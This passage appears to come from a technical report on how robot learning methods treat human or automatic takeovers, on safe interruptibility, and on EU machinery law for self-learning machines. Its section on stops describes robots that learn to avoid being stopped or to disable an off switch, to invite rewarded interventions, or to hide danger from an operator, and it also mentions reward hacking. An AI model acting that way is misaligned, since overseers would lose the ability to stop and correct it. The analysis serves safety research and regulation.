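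Across the fleet, a robot or its software developed a fault about every 22 minutes, or roughly once every 35 hours per robot. The system restarted the affected part while the other robots carried on, and the faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' total time.

### Robots at customers' sites

In November 2026, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* said that reinforcement learning from deployment had recently become practical at scale, and gave RECAP as its example. But the best figures from paying customers come from robots that had learned by copying.

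Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two companies that use π0.6, the model without RECAP's labels. Ultra's robots packed online orders in a warehouse for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people controlled the robots for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Adding Weave's own data to the model's general training reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%.

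At both companies, remote staff step in when the robot has trouble, and Ultra uses the data from these interventions to improve the next model. The figures measure how often the robots needed help, not how often they damaged something or came too close to a person.

Physical Intelligence extended the idea of labelling bad data in its later model π0.7, which receives notes on the quality and speed of each training attempt, so the company can keep failed or slow attempts in the data. The Decoder reported in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* that this single model matched the specialised versions of π∗0.6 on laundry, espresso and boxes.

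Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets outside companies upload data and fine-tune the latest models. The companies collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on their robot and use its failures to decide which data to collect next. One early partner, Actor, has an autonomous wheel loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab.

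In this loop, each company decides what counts as a failure, and a wheel loader can do far more harm than an arm that folds shirts. Success at one site also may not predict success at the next. The research group Epoch AI cautions that most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings, and that nobody should assume a skill will transfer unless the developers have shown it does.

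## When a person or a backup controller takes over

RECAP labels everything an operator does during a takeover as good, but a robot could learn other things from being stopped. Suppose a robot arm is pushing a memory card into a computer and the card starts to tilt. An operator takes control, straightens the card and lets the arm carry on. The record now contains the arm's bad push, the moment the operator stepped in, and the operator's movements. Researchers disagree about which of these a robot should learn from, and how.

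### How HIL-SERL stores a takeover

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that learns manipulation tasks on real robot arms. A success detector gives a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. An operator watches the robot practise and can take over at any step with a 3D mouse.

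The program keeps two stores of experience. The demonstration store starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the practice store collects everything that happens while the robot learns. The operator's corrections go into both stores, but the policy's own steps go only into the practice store. Each training batch draws half its steps from each store, so a correction comes up much more often than one of the policy's own steps. If the demonstration store holds 2,500 steps of demonstrations and 1,500 of corrections, and the practice store holds 30,000 steps, the program draws each correction about 8.5 times as often.

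HIL-SERL doesn't copy the corrections. A critic estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in situation s, and training moves this estimate towards

r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next situation. The action a′ comes from the current policy, even if the operator did something else at that point. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates. A correction therefore has a lasting influence only if it leads to success, and the robot can become better than its operator.

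Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, especially early in training, because the critic then overestimates how well the arm is doing. They don't explain the mechanism, but it is probably as follows. The arm tilts the card, and the operator takes over and completes the insertion in 30 steps. With γ = 0.97, success is worth 0.97³⁰, or about 0.40, at the moment of the takeover. The recorded data has no examples of where the arm's own movements would lead from there, so the network tends to give them similar estimates. If the untrained arm would succeed only 5% of the time, their true value is about 0.02. When the operator only straightens the card and lets go, the arm has to finish the insertion itself, and its failures lower the estimate.

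The operators made long takeovers at first, then shortened them as the policy improved. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every minor mistake made the policy depend on help, so they wrote a standard procedure for their operators.

For comparison, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained policies that copied the operator, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. These are some of the results, with 100 test attempts for each figure:

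| Task | Training time | Success, copying the operator | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, copying → HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 → 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 → 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 → 8.8 s |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 → 13.6 s |
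| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 → 7.2 s |

A run of 100 successes doesn't rule out an occasional failure, but these skills are very reliable by the standards of robot learning. The takeovers made a large difference on two tasks. Without them, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel. On a third task, flipping an object in a pan, it succeeded 100% of the time with or without takeovers.

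HIL-SERL did much worse in tests by Zhao and colleagues, failing all 15 attempts to hang a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. Objects in these tests could be up to 30 cm away along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the arm could rotate freely. The perfect scores therefore depend partly on a small workspace.

Luo, Xu and colleagues report that training didn't damage the delicate computer parts, and the assembled computer started up. For tasks with contact, they rely on a low-level controller that limits how hard the arm can push. The reward doesn't depend on force, and the robot isn't penalised for being stopped.

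### A takeover as a penalty

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use takeovers as the reward signal. The robot gets −1 on the step just before a takeover and 0 on every other step, so it needs no success detector. They argue that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver only learns to brake late, when it would be better to learn to avoid such situations.

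The penalty also lowers the estimated values of earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action five steps before the penalised one has a value of about −0.59, while an action that avoids the takeover has a value of 0. The car therefore learns to slow down earlier.

In simulated tests, RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger, a family of methods that copy corrections. The gap was wider with weaker experts. But the expert in these tests was a program, and its more realistic version usually intervened when the robot's current action was clearly worse than the expert's.

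Real people seem to behave differently. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in 24 training runs. The robot's individual actions were about as good when people took over as at other times. People tended to step in when the robot had made no progress for a while, so the −1 may come well after the mistake that caused the trouble. When four other people supervised two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the practice allowed.

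A robot trained with RLIF could earn the highest possible return by standing still if operators stepped in only to prevent accidents. To avoid this, operators would also have to take over when the robot is idle, as people tend to do.

### Ignoring the two seconds before a takeover

A program can also leave out the actions before a takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, do this in Sirius, where the robot copies its own and its operator's past actions with different weights. Their operator took about two seconds to react, which is roughly 15 robot actions, so Sirius gives the 15 actions before each takeover a weight of zero. It raises the operator's corrections to half the training data and leaves the share of demonstrations unchanged. The weight of each kind of step is its intended share divided by its actual share. For a made-up record of 10,000 steps,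 this gives:

| Kind of step | Steps | Actual share | Intended share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 3,000 | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Operator's corrections | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The 15 actions before each takeover | 500 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 5,500 | 55% | 20% | 0.36 |

Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on a real arm than with the best earlier methods. The hardware figures come from one training run per method, 32 attempts per policy and a single operator. In simulation, success dropped when they treated the 15 actions like any others.

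A weight of zero stops the robot from copying the bad push but doesn't teach it to avoid the push. If the same push happened elsewhere without a takeover, Sirius still copies it with a weight of 0.36. The window also has to match the operator's reaction time. If the operator takes four seconds to react, the window would start after the mistake.

Sirius also deals with safe experience crowding out the rare failures, a problem that made other robots forget dangers. When storage was limited to 500 attempts, Liu and colleagues got the best results by throwing away the attempts with the fewest takeovers. On one task, a policy trained on the remaining 15% or so of the data did at least as well as one trained on all of it.

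### How far to trust the operator

Sirius treats all corrections as equally good, but Zhao and colleagues found that operators are more consistent in some situations than others. In 20 demonstrations of the knot task, people picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied a lot where the task needed precision.

Their method trains a separate network to predict the operator's average action and the spread σ around it in each situation. The policy then learns to maximise

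critic's estimate − λ(s) × (squared distance from the operator's average action)

apart from a scaling factor. λ(s) is a Lagrange multiplier, like the price that kept the Minitaur from tilting too far, but it has a different value in each situation. It rises while the squared distance is above 6σ + 0.1 and falls while it is below. With a spread of 0.02 the limit is 0.22, and with a spread of 0.2 it is 1.3. So the policy stays close to the operator where the operator is consistent, and elsewhere it mostly follows the critic.

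After an hour of training, the robot hung the knot in all 15 test attempts. A policy that only copied the operator succeeded in 8. On another task, closing a bin, Zhao and colleagues replaced λ(s) with a fixed value of 0.5. The robot learned just as quickly at first, but its success rate dropped as it received more imperfect corrections.

Corrections are even less reliable on a humanoid, because the operator has to match its whole body and both hands. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull a hand back before making progress, and *ROVE* (2026), a method from XPeng Robotics and several universities, allows for this. As in RECAP, the robot gets −1 per step and a large penalty for failure, here −500. It also gets −500 after a takeover, but only once the operator's clumsy stage is over.

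Suppose the clumsy stage lasts 100 steps and the rest of the job takes 200. The return is about −800 at the start of the takeover and −200 once the real recovery begins. If the penalty came at the start of the takeover, the clumsy movements would have returns between −300 and −200 and would look like part of a competent recovery.

Over three rounds of practice and corrections, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. A policy that copied all the corrections did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, which is a reason to be cautious about RECAP's rule that corrections always count as good.

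### A takeover as a hint

Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that corrections were often mediocre, and that people sometimes solved the task in a different way than the robot was learning. Their method, Q-OIL, therefore uses corrections as hints about where to explore. Each step under the operator's control earns a bonus on top of the task reward.

With a simple version of this, the learning rule would favour mistakes that bring in the operator. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 per step, a takeover lasts 10 steps and the discount factor is 0.97. The bonuses make the takeover worth about 4.4, so the bad push that leads to it is worth about 4.2, while finishing the task properly earns only 1.

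Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, moves towards

task reward + bonus + γ × (task critic's estimate for the next situation)

The operator's steps still get the bonus, but the bad push doesn't, because the estimate for the next situation excludes bonuses. As the robot improves, takeovers become rarer and the bonus has less influence.

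In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew. On a real Franka arm, Q-OIL had 10–50% higher success rates than the other methods on three tasks and needed almost 30% less human effort, though only one person supervised the training. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a large pretrained model on a two-armed robot. The robot then put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half of 30 attempts, while the strongest alternative never completed the task.

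### Rescues that hide a danger

Q-OIL keeps the mistake from being credited with the bonus, but the mistake can still be credited with the reward for success. If the operator saves the attempt, the bad push is part of an attempt that ended well. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with a record in which the operator had rescued every attempt that was going wrong. All the attempts ended in success, and a method that tried to learn values from the record did poorly.

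A recovery policy causes the same problem. Suppose a walking robot reaches a bend. A wide turn earns a reward of 8. A sharp turn earns 10, but half the time the robot tilts so far that the recovery policy takes over. The recovery policy catches the robot 98% of the time, and the penalty for a fall is 100.

| | Wide turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|
| With the recovery policy | 8 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100) = 8.9 |
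| Without the recovery policy | 8 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 |

In the robot's experience, steering towards danger looks harmless and slightly better than the safe route. If somebody then removes the recovery policy, the robot falls at every second bend.

Some programs add another error by crediting the policy with the rescue. Suppose the robot is tilting and the policy proposes leaning further. The recovery policy steps back instead, and the attempt turns out 6 better than the forecast. If the program records "lean further" with an advantage of +6, the policy learns to lean further when the robot is already tilting. Recovery RL, the cautious method from the catwalk tests, records the proposed action in this way. *SafeExplorer* notes that this is consistent with Recovery RL's own learning rule, but shows that it distorts PPO, which assumes that the policy itself produced the data.

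### A gradient that leaves out the rescue

*SafeExplorer* corrects the second error by changing the policy's weights in this direction:

average over attempts of [return × sum over the policy's own steps of ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The sum excludes every step that the recovery policy controlled.

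Skipping these steps keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices, the recovery policy's choices and the world's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which only the terms for the policy's own choices depend on its weights. If the policy controlled steps 1, 2 and 5 and the recovery policy controlled steps 3 and 4, only the terms for steps 1, 2 and 5 remain in the gradient.

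The usual correction, importance sampling, divides the policy's probability of taking each action by the recovery policy's probability of taking it. Many recovery policies always take the same action in a given situation, which leaves this ratio undefined. The gradient in *SafeExplorer* doesn't use the recovery policy's probabilities.

However, it is unbiased only for the return with rescues included, so the sharp turn would still be worth 8.9. The method also makes rescues less attractive because the robot earns no task reward during a rescue and the delay discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 50-step rescue reduces later rewards to 61% of their value. If that cuts the value of a rescued sharp turn from 10 to 6, the average falls to about 7 and the wide turn becomes the better choice. A very short rescue would barely reduce the value, so this protection depends on how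 long rescues take.

The policy also learns to copy the recovery policy, but only from rescues that succeeded. In simulation, the full method had far fewer falls during training than PPO without a recovery policy:

| Falls during training | HalfCheetah, which moves in a flat plane | Ant | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery policy | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Full method | 15 | 866 | 830 |

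Counting the falls from training the recovery policy reduces the improvement on the Ant from a factor of 43 to a factor of 2. The improvement on the Go1 also shrinks when these falls are counted.

It is unclear how much the unbiased gradient contributed. A version that treated rescue steps as the policy's own had 3.4 to 11 times as many falls as the full method, but the two also differ in other ways. A version that combined the unbiased gradient with an ordinary critic earned the lowest reward of any version on HalfCheetah. On the Ant, copying successful rescues seems to have mattered most. The full method reached the target reward in all ten runs, while no version without this selective copying did so in more than two.

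The researchers switched off the recovery policy to see what the policies could do alone. In this test, the Ant fell 90 times after training with the full method and 939 times after training with PPO. The Go1 received less reward without its recovery policy, which was still controlling about 5% of its steps late in training.

Such checks can also happen during training. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to choose between the learning policy and two automatic helpers, one that moves the arm back to a demonstrated path and one that runs scripted movements. The program receives a small penalty each time it uses a helper. It also periodically makes the policy work unaided, for longer if the policy does well, so that success with help isn't mistaken for skill. On five tasks with a physical arm, the method averaged 89.7% success with a human intervention rate of 0.77%,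 compared with 83.7% and 54% for HIL-SERL.

### Stops that should teach nothing

The methods so far assume that a takeover marks a mistake or shows something useful, but a person may also stop a robot for reasons unrelated to its work. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, even though its owner stopped it to keep it dry and still wants the boxes from outside.

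A robot that loses reward whenever somebody stops it may also learn to prevent the stop, for example by disabling the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if repeated stops don't change what it eventually learns, so that it comes to act as if nobody would ever stop it again.

Whether this works depends on how the learning rule looks ahead. The estimate for the current action moves towards one of these targets:

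- Q-learning: reward + γ × (highest estimate for any action in the next situation)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (estimate for the action the robot actually takes next)

The proof uses a small example with γ = 0.5. A robot can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by taking a route through a second place. Without stops, the route is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. If a person makes the robot do something worth 0 at least half the time when it reaches the second place, the route is worth less than 1.75, so staying is worth more.

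Sarsa's estimates include the forced action because the robot carries it out, so a robot using Sarsa learns to stay where it is. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available at the second place, even when the robot was forced to take a different one, so the route keeps its value of 2.

Sarsa needs only a small change. In Safe Sarsa, the target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one it was forced to take. HIL-SERL's critic uses the same kind of target, so when an operator takes over, their first action doesn't affect the value estimate for the policy's last action.

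The program also has to record the forced action correctly. If it records "carry a box, reward 0" when a person shut the robot down in the rain, even Q-learning will learn that carrying boxes is worthless. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat a stop as a temporary change in what the robot does rather than an event in its surroundings.

### Where a physical robot breaks the proof

The proof for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa makes assumptions that a physical robot can't meet:

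- The robot can be in only a finite number of situations, and can get from any of them to any other. Real robots break things, and a robot with a snapped gripper can't return to the situation before the accident.
- The robot has a separate estimate for each action in each situation. A robot with cameras almost never sees the same image twice, so it needs a neural network, in which training on one situation also changes the estimates for others.
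- The learning rate shrinks over time in a particular way. Engineers often keep it fixed so that the robot can go on adapting.
- The robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often, including the actions that people want to stop.

Because of the last condition, a stop must sometimes fail. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that the robot obeys a stop at step t is 1 − 1/ln t. After a million steps, or about 28 hours at ten steps a second, the robot would still ignore about one stop in 14, which is too often for an emergency stop. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so the robot may avoid useful work for a long time before its estimates recover.

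Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be safely interruptible. The gradient in *SafeExplorer* isn't, because it maximizes return with the takeovers included. A robot trained this way would learn to stay inside the warehouse to avoid being stopped for rain, which is a fault. The same effect is useful at the bend, where the robot should learn to keep away from whatever triggers a rescue. The learning rule doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the designers have to decide which kinds of stop the robot should learn to avoid.

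Safe interruptibility also assumes that the designers specified the reward correctly. If the reward for carrying a cup leaves out the people nearby, a safely interruptible arm will learn to swing the cup past someone's face, no matter how often an operator stops it. An arm trained with RLIF would learn from those stops, but it would also benefit from any movement that kept the operator from noticing the danger.

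## European law on machines that keep learning

From 20 January 2027, European law will limit what a machine may learn. Manufacturers who sell machines in the European Union will have to follow *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. It applies to almost anything with a drive system and a moving part, so it covers most robots. It leaves out some household appliances and machinery built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. Machines that reached the market under the old directive can stay there.

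Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the 2023 text uses neither "robot" nor "AI". The text refers to autonomy and to "self-evolving behaviour", a term it doesn't define.

### Two categories that need an outside assessment

Manufacturers can check most kinds of machine themselves. For the categories in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation with official approval to assess products. Two of these categories concern learning:

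- Item 5 covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions.
- Item 6 covers machines with a system of this kind built in.

A safety function reduces a risk that could increase if the function fails. A camera system that stops a robot arm when somebody comes close has a safety function. A network that chooses how to grip a box normally doesn't. A robot can therefore practise on the job, as the espresso robot did, without outside assessment under these two items, as long as fixed systems keep people safe.

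For item 6, notified bodies assess only the built-in system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). A notified body could therefore approve a person detector without examining how the arm learns to move. A type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years.

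### What a learning machine has to do

Annex III sets safety requirements for all machines, and some of them apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy. These apply whether or not the learning part has a safety function, so they also cover the network that controls how a robot grips boxes.

The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A safety filter could keep the machine within a set space. Defining the task is harder because, as Mahler notes, the user often decides what a robot does and where, and may change both. A robot can also be dangerous without leaving its movement space, for example when its arm swings a cup past somebody's face.

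Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. This duty doesn't cover the network that moves the arm, so the record may contain nothing about a near miss that the safety system failed to notice. The data are also kept only to prove to the authorities that the machine complies, and Mahler expects that people investigating an accident may have trouble getting access to them.

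European law requires that it be "possible at all times to correct the machinery" so that it stays safe. This requirement does not cover what the machine learns from a correction. Another rule is stricter, since nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. The schedule in Orseau and Armstrong's proof would break this rule because it lets a robot sometimes ignore a stop.

The requirement that affects learning most applies to every control system. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". Read literally, this rules out any learning method that relies on having dangerous accidents, and any that merely caps their average number. The regulation softens this slightly, because where current technology can't fully meet a requirement,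 the manufacturer has to come as close as possible.

Manufacturers must also assess in advance the hazards they can foresee as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. Reward hacking is by definition unintended, as when the drawer robot began pulling out the upper drawer more often. A manufacturer who assessed only the intended evolution would miss such cases, although the ban on hazardous changes would still cover them.

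### Does a frozen network count?

Most robots on sale use networks that were trained before sale and no longer change. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that these networks also count as self-evolving, including policies that engineers trained by reinforcement learning and then froze, because their behaviour came from learning and is hard to predict whether or not the learning continues. TÜV AI.Lab disagrees in *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), arguing that fully trained systems fall outside these rules.

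Intertek and TÜV AI.Lab both have a stake in which reading prevails. Intertek sells assessments, and its reading would make more of them compulsory. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German testing companies, used the narrow reading to argue that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, should continue to apply to machines.

The wording fits the narrow reading better, because "self-evolving" and "intended evolution" both describe change during the machine's working life, and a frozen network doesn't change. An early draft of Annex I also listed all AI systems that ensure safety functions, so the wording that replaced it presumably covers fewer of them.

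The purpose of the rules supports the broad reading. Mahler quotes the regulation's preamble, which gives "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" as reasons for stricter treatment. A frozen network also depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that is still learning.

In an intermediate case, a supplier freezes the network on each robot but replaces it every few weeks with a version trained on data from the whole fleet. The robots' behaviour keeps evolving, though no robot changes its own network.

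Even under the narrow reading, the maker of a frozen person detector that is sold separately may need an outside assessment by a notified body. Devices that detect people are in Part B of Annex I, where manufacturers can certify their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards (technical standards that the European Commission has officially recognised) covering all the relevant requirements. At the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), in April, participants raised concerns that existing standards only partly cover the requirements on AI.

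### Unfinished guidance and a change to the AI Act

The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Machinery Regulation. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions that the experts hold a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. They cover protection against tampering, seat belts, vibration and overhead power lines. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions.

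Until July 2026, a learning safety system in a machine was due to come under both the regulation and the AI Act. That month, the European Union moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where only a few of that law's provisions apply directly. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with safety at work, explains that a manufacturer therefore shouldn't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

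The AI Act's requirements will reach machinery through the Machinery Regulation instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces the new provisions, which oblige the Commission to add matching requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and include risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. TÜV AI.Lab had warned in March that taking products out of the AI Act could leave a gap of five to ten years. The deadline avoids this gap on paper, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products start on the same day.

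The dispute over the term "self-evolving" also affects the new requirements. Mahler explains that the AI Act treats a machine's safety component as high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment. If frozen networks don't count as self-evolving, many of them may avoid both the assessment and the requirements that start in 2028.

### A warehouse arm that retrains every night

Suppose an arm lifts boxes from pallets onto a conveyor belt. Every night, a program trains its policy on the day's attempts and installs the new version before the morning shift. The Annex III rules for self-evolving machines apply, because the arm's behaviour changes after sale. Whether a notified body has to be involved under items 5 and 6 depends on what protects the people nearby:

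| What stops the arm when somebody comes close | Outside assessment under items 5 and 6 |
|---|---|
| A laser scanner with a fixed program | No |
| A camera network that also retrains every night | Yes, for the camera network only |
| A camera network that never changes after sale | Disputed |

The camera network is hard to certify because it retrains every night. A certificate for one set of weights would be out of date after the first night, and there would be about 1,800 versions over five years. The notified body would have to approve the training procedure and its limits as well as the first network. Full quality assurance, one of the procedures open to manufacturers, looks like a better fit because it examines how the manufacturer designs and tests its products.

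The manufacturer must also log each safety software version uploaded after the sale and keep the record for five years. It isn't clear whether this covers versions that the arm computes for itself, since nobody uploads them.

A machine needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
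- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes it necessary to add guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or to take extra measures for stability or strength.

Whoever makes such a change becomes the manufacturer in law and has to carry out the new assessment, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. For the warehouse arm, this could work out as follows:

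| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| A nightly update makes the arm 5% faster, within its speed limit | No, because the manufacturer planned for it |
| The warehouse owner changes the reward to favour speed, and the arm hits things more often until the owner restores the old reward | Probably not, because nobody had to add a guard or protective device |
| The owner retrains the arm to work beside a walkway and has to connect a new light barrier to the safety system | Yes, and the owner becomes the manufacturer |
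| A nightly update teaches the arm to swing boxes over a walkway | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the manufacturer planned the retraining but not the swing. If the "modification" is the planned update, nothing the arm learns overnight can count as substantial. If it is the new behaviour, the manufacturer may need a new assessment when the arm learns something unsafe overnight, and must first detect that this has happened. Under the AI Act, changes that the provider set out and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, but the Commission doesn't have to carry that rule over into the Machinery Regulation. In April, the drafting group reported slow progress on substantial modification.

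The swing may still be illegal. If the walkway lies outside the arm's defined movement space, the swing breaks the rule that the control system must keep the arm inside that space. If the walkway lies inside the space, the manufacturer should have considered the people who walk there.

### Checking the arm again each morning

Suppose the manufacturer wants to retest the arm after every update. If a version makes no dangerous mistake in N attempts, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 picks takes about 3,000 picks without a failure, or five hours at 600 picks an hour. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 picks takes 500 hours, or three weeks, and the arm would have retrained about 20 times by then. Even at one failure in 100,000 picks, an arm working 16 hours a day would have a dangerous failure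 about every ten days. Combining the results from many nights doesn't solve the problem, because each version may have a different failure rate.

A mathematical proof could replace some of the testing if it still held after the update. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon studied agents whose plans are finite-state machines, which list the possible states and the conditions for moving between them. A program first proves that the plan meets its safety constraints. The agent then learns by making small changes to the plan, which the program rechecks and repairs if necessary. Gordon proved that certain kinds of change always preserve certain kinds of constraint, so those cases need no new check. For the others, she developed methods that recheck only what the change affects.

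Suppose a plan lets the arm start carrying a box only when the safety gate is shut, and a program has proved that the arm never carries a box while the gate is open. The arm then learns to wait until the conveyor is also empty. This only narrows the condition for carrying, so every sequence of steps the arm can still take was already possible, and the proof still holds. If the arm learns a new way of getting from "wait" to "carry", the program has to check the plan again. But even a narrower condition can break other kinds of guarantee, such as that every box eventually arrives, because the conveyor may never be empty.

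These results don't extend to neural networks, which have no list of separate transitions to narrow or delete. Each weight affects the robot's behaviour in many situations. Suppose a simple policy sets the arm's speed to k times the distance to the nearest object, and k is 0.5 per second. Within 1 m of a person, the arm never moves faster than 0.5 metres per second. One night it trains only on boxes 2 to 3 m from anything else, where moving faster saves time, and k rises to 0.7. The arm can now move at 0.7 metres per second when it is 1 m from a person, although none of the night's data involved people. A real network has millions of weights. TÜV AI.Lab lists severe errors after seemingly minor changes among the risks specific to AI.

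The practical answer is to keep the learning out of the safety functions. A fixed filter that checks every command gives the same protection whichever policy sends the commands, so its approval remains valid when the policy changes overnight. The regulation encourages this design because items 5 and 6 don't apply to it. But the filter protects only against the dangers it measures. A warehouse can also make each new version pass a fixed set of tests before the morning shift, and go back to the previous version if it fails. Like the check for wrong-object failures in the drawer task, these tests catch only the failures somebody has thought to test for.

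### Robots that fall when they stop

The usual rules for machines don't solve the problem of stopping a humanoid robot safely. Annex III requires a normal stop control that brings the machine safely to a halt, after which the power to its motors must be cut off. A warehouse arm can then hold its position with brakes, but a standing humanoid may fall on somebody, even though Annex III also requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over.

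The regulation allows an operational stop that leaves the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. An emergency stop may also trigger "safeguard movements", which could include kneeling or sitting down. The emergency stop must work quickly and without creating additional risks, but the regulation gives no figures for how fast a humanoid must get down or how far away people must stand.

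Such details are normally left to standards. In 2025, a working group of the International Organization for Standardization was drafting ISO 25785-1, on the safety of industrial mobile robots that must balance actively on legs or wheels. An international standard gives manufacturers the legal benefit of a harmonised one only once the Commission has recognised it. International standards can also differ from the regulation. At the Commission's meeting in April, France objected that the draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk assessment, allows alternatives to the physical guards that the regulation requires. This matters for robots that walk among people, since nobody can put a fence around them.

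A standard for how robots keep their balance would also leave open how the law treats a humanoid that keeps learning to walk. If staying upright protects the people around it, the walking policy may have a safety function. The policy would then need an outside assessment, unlike the policy that grips boxes.
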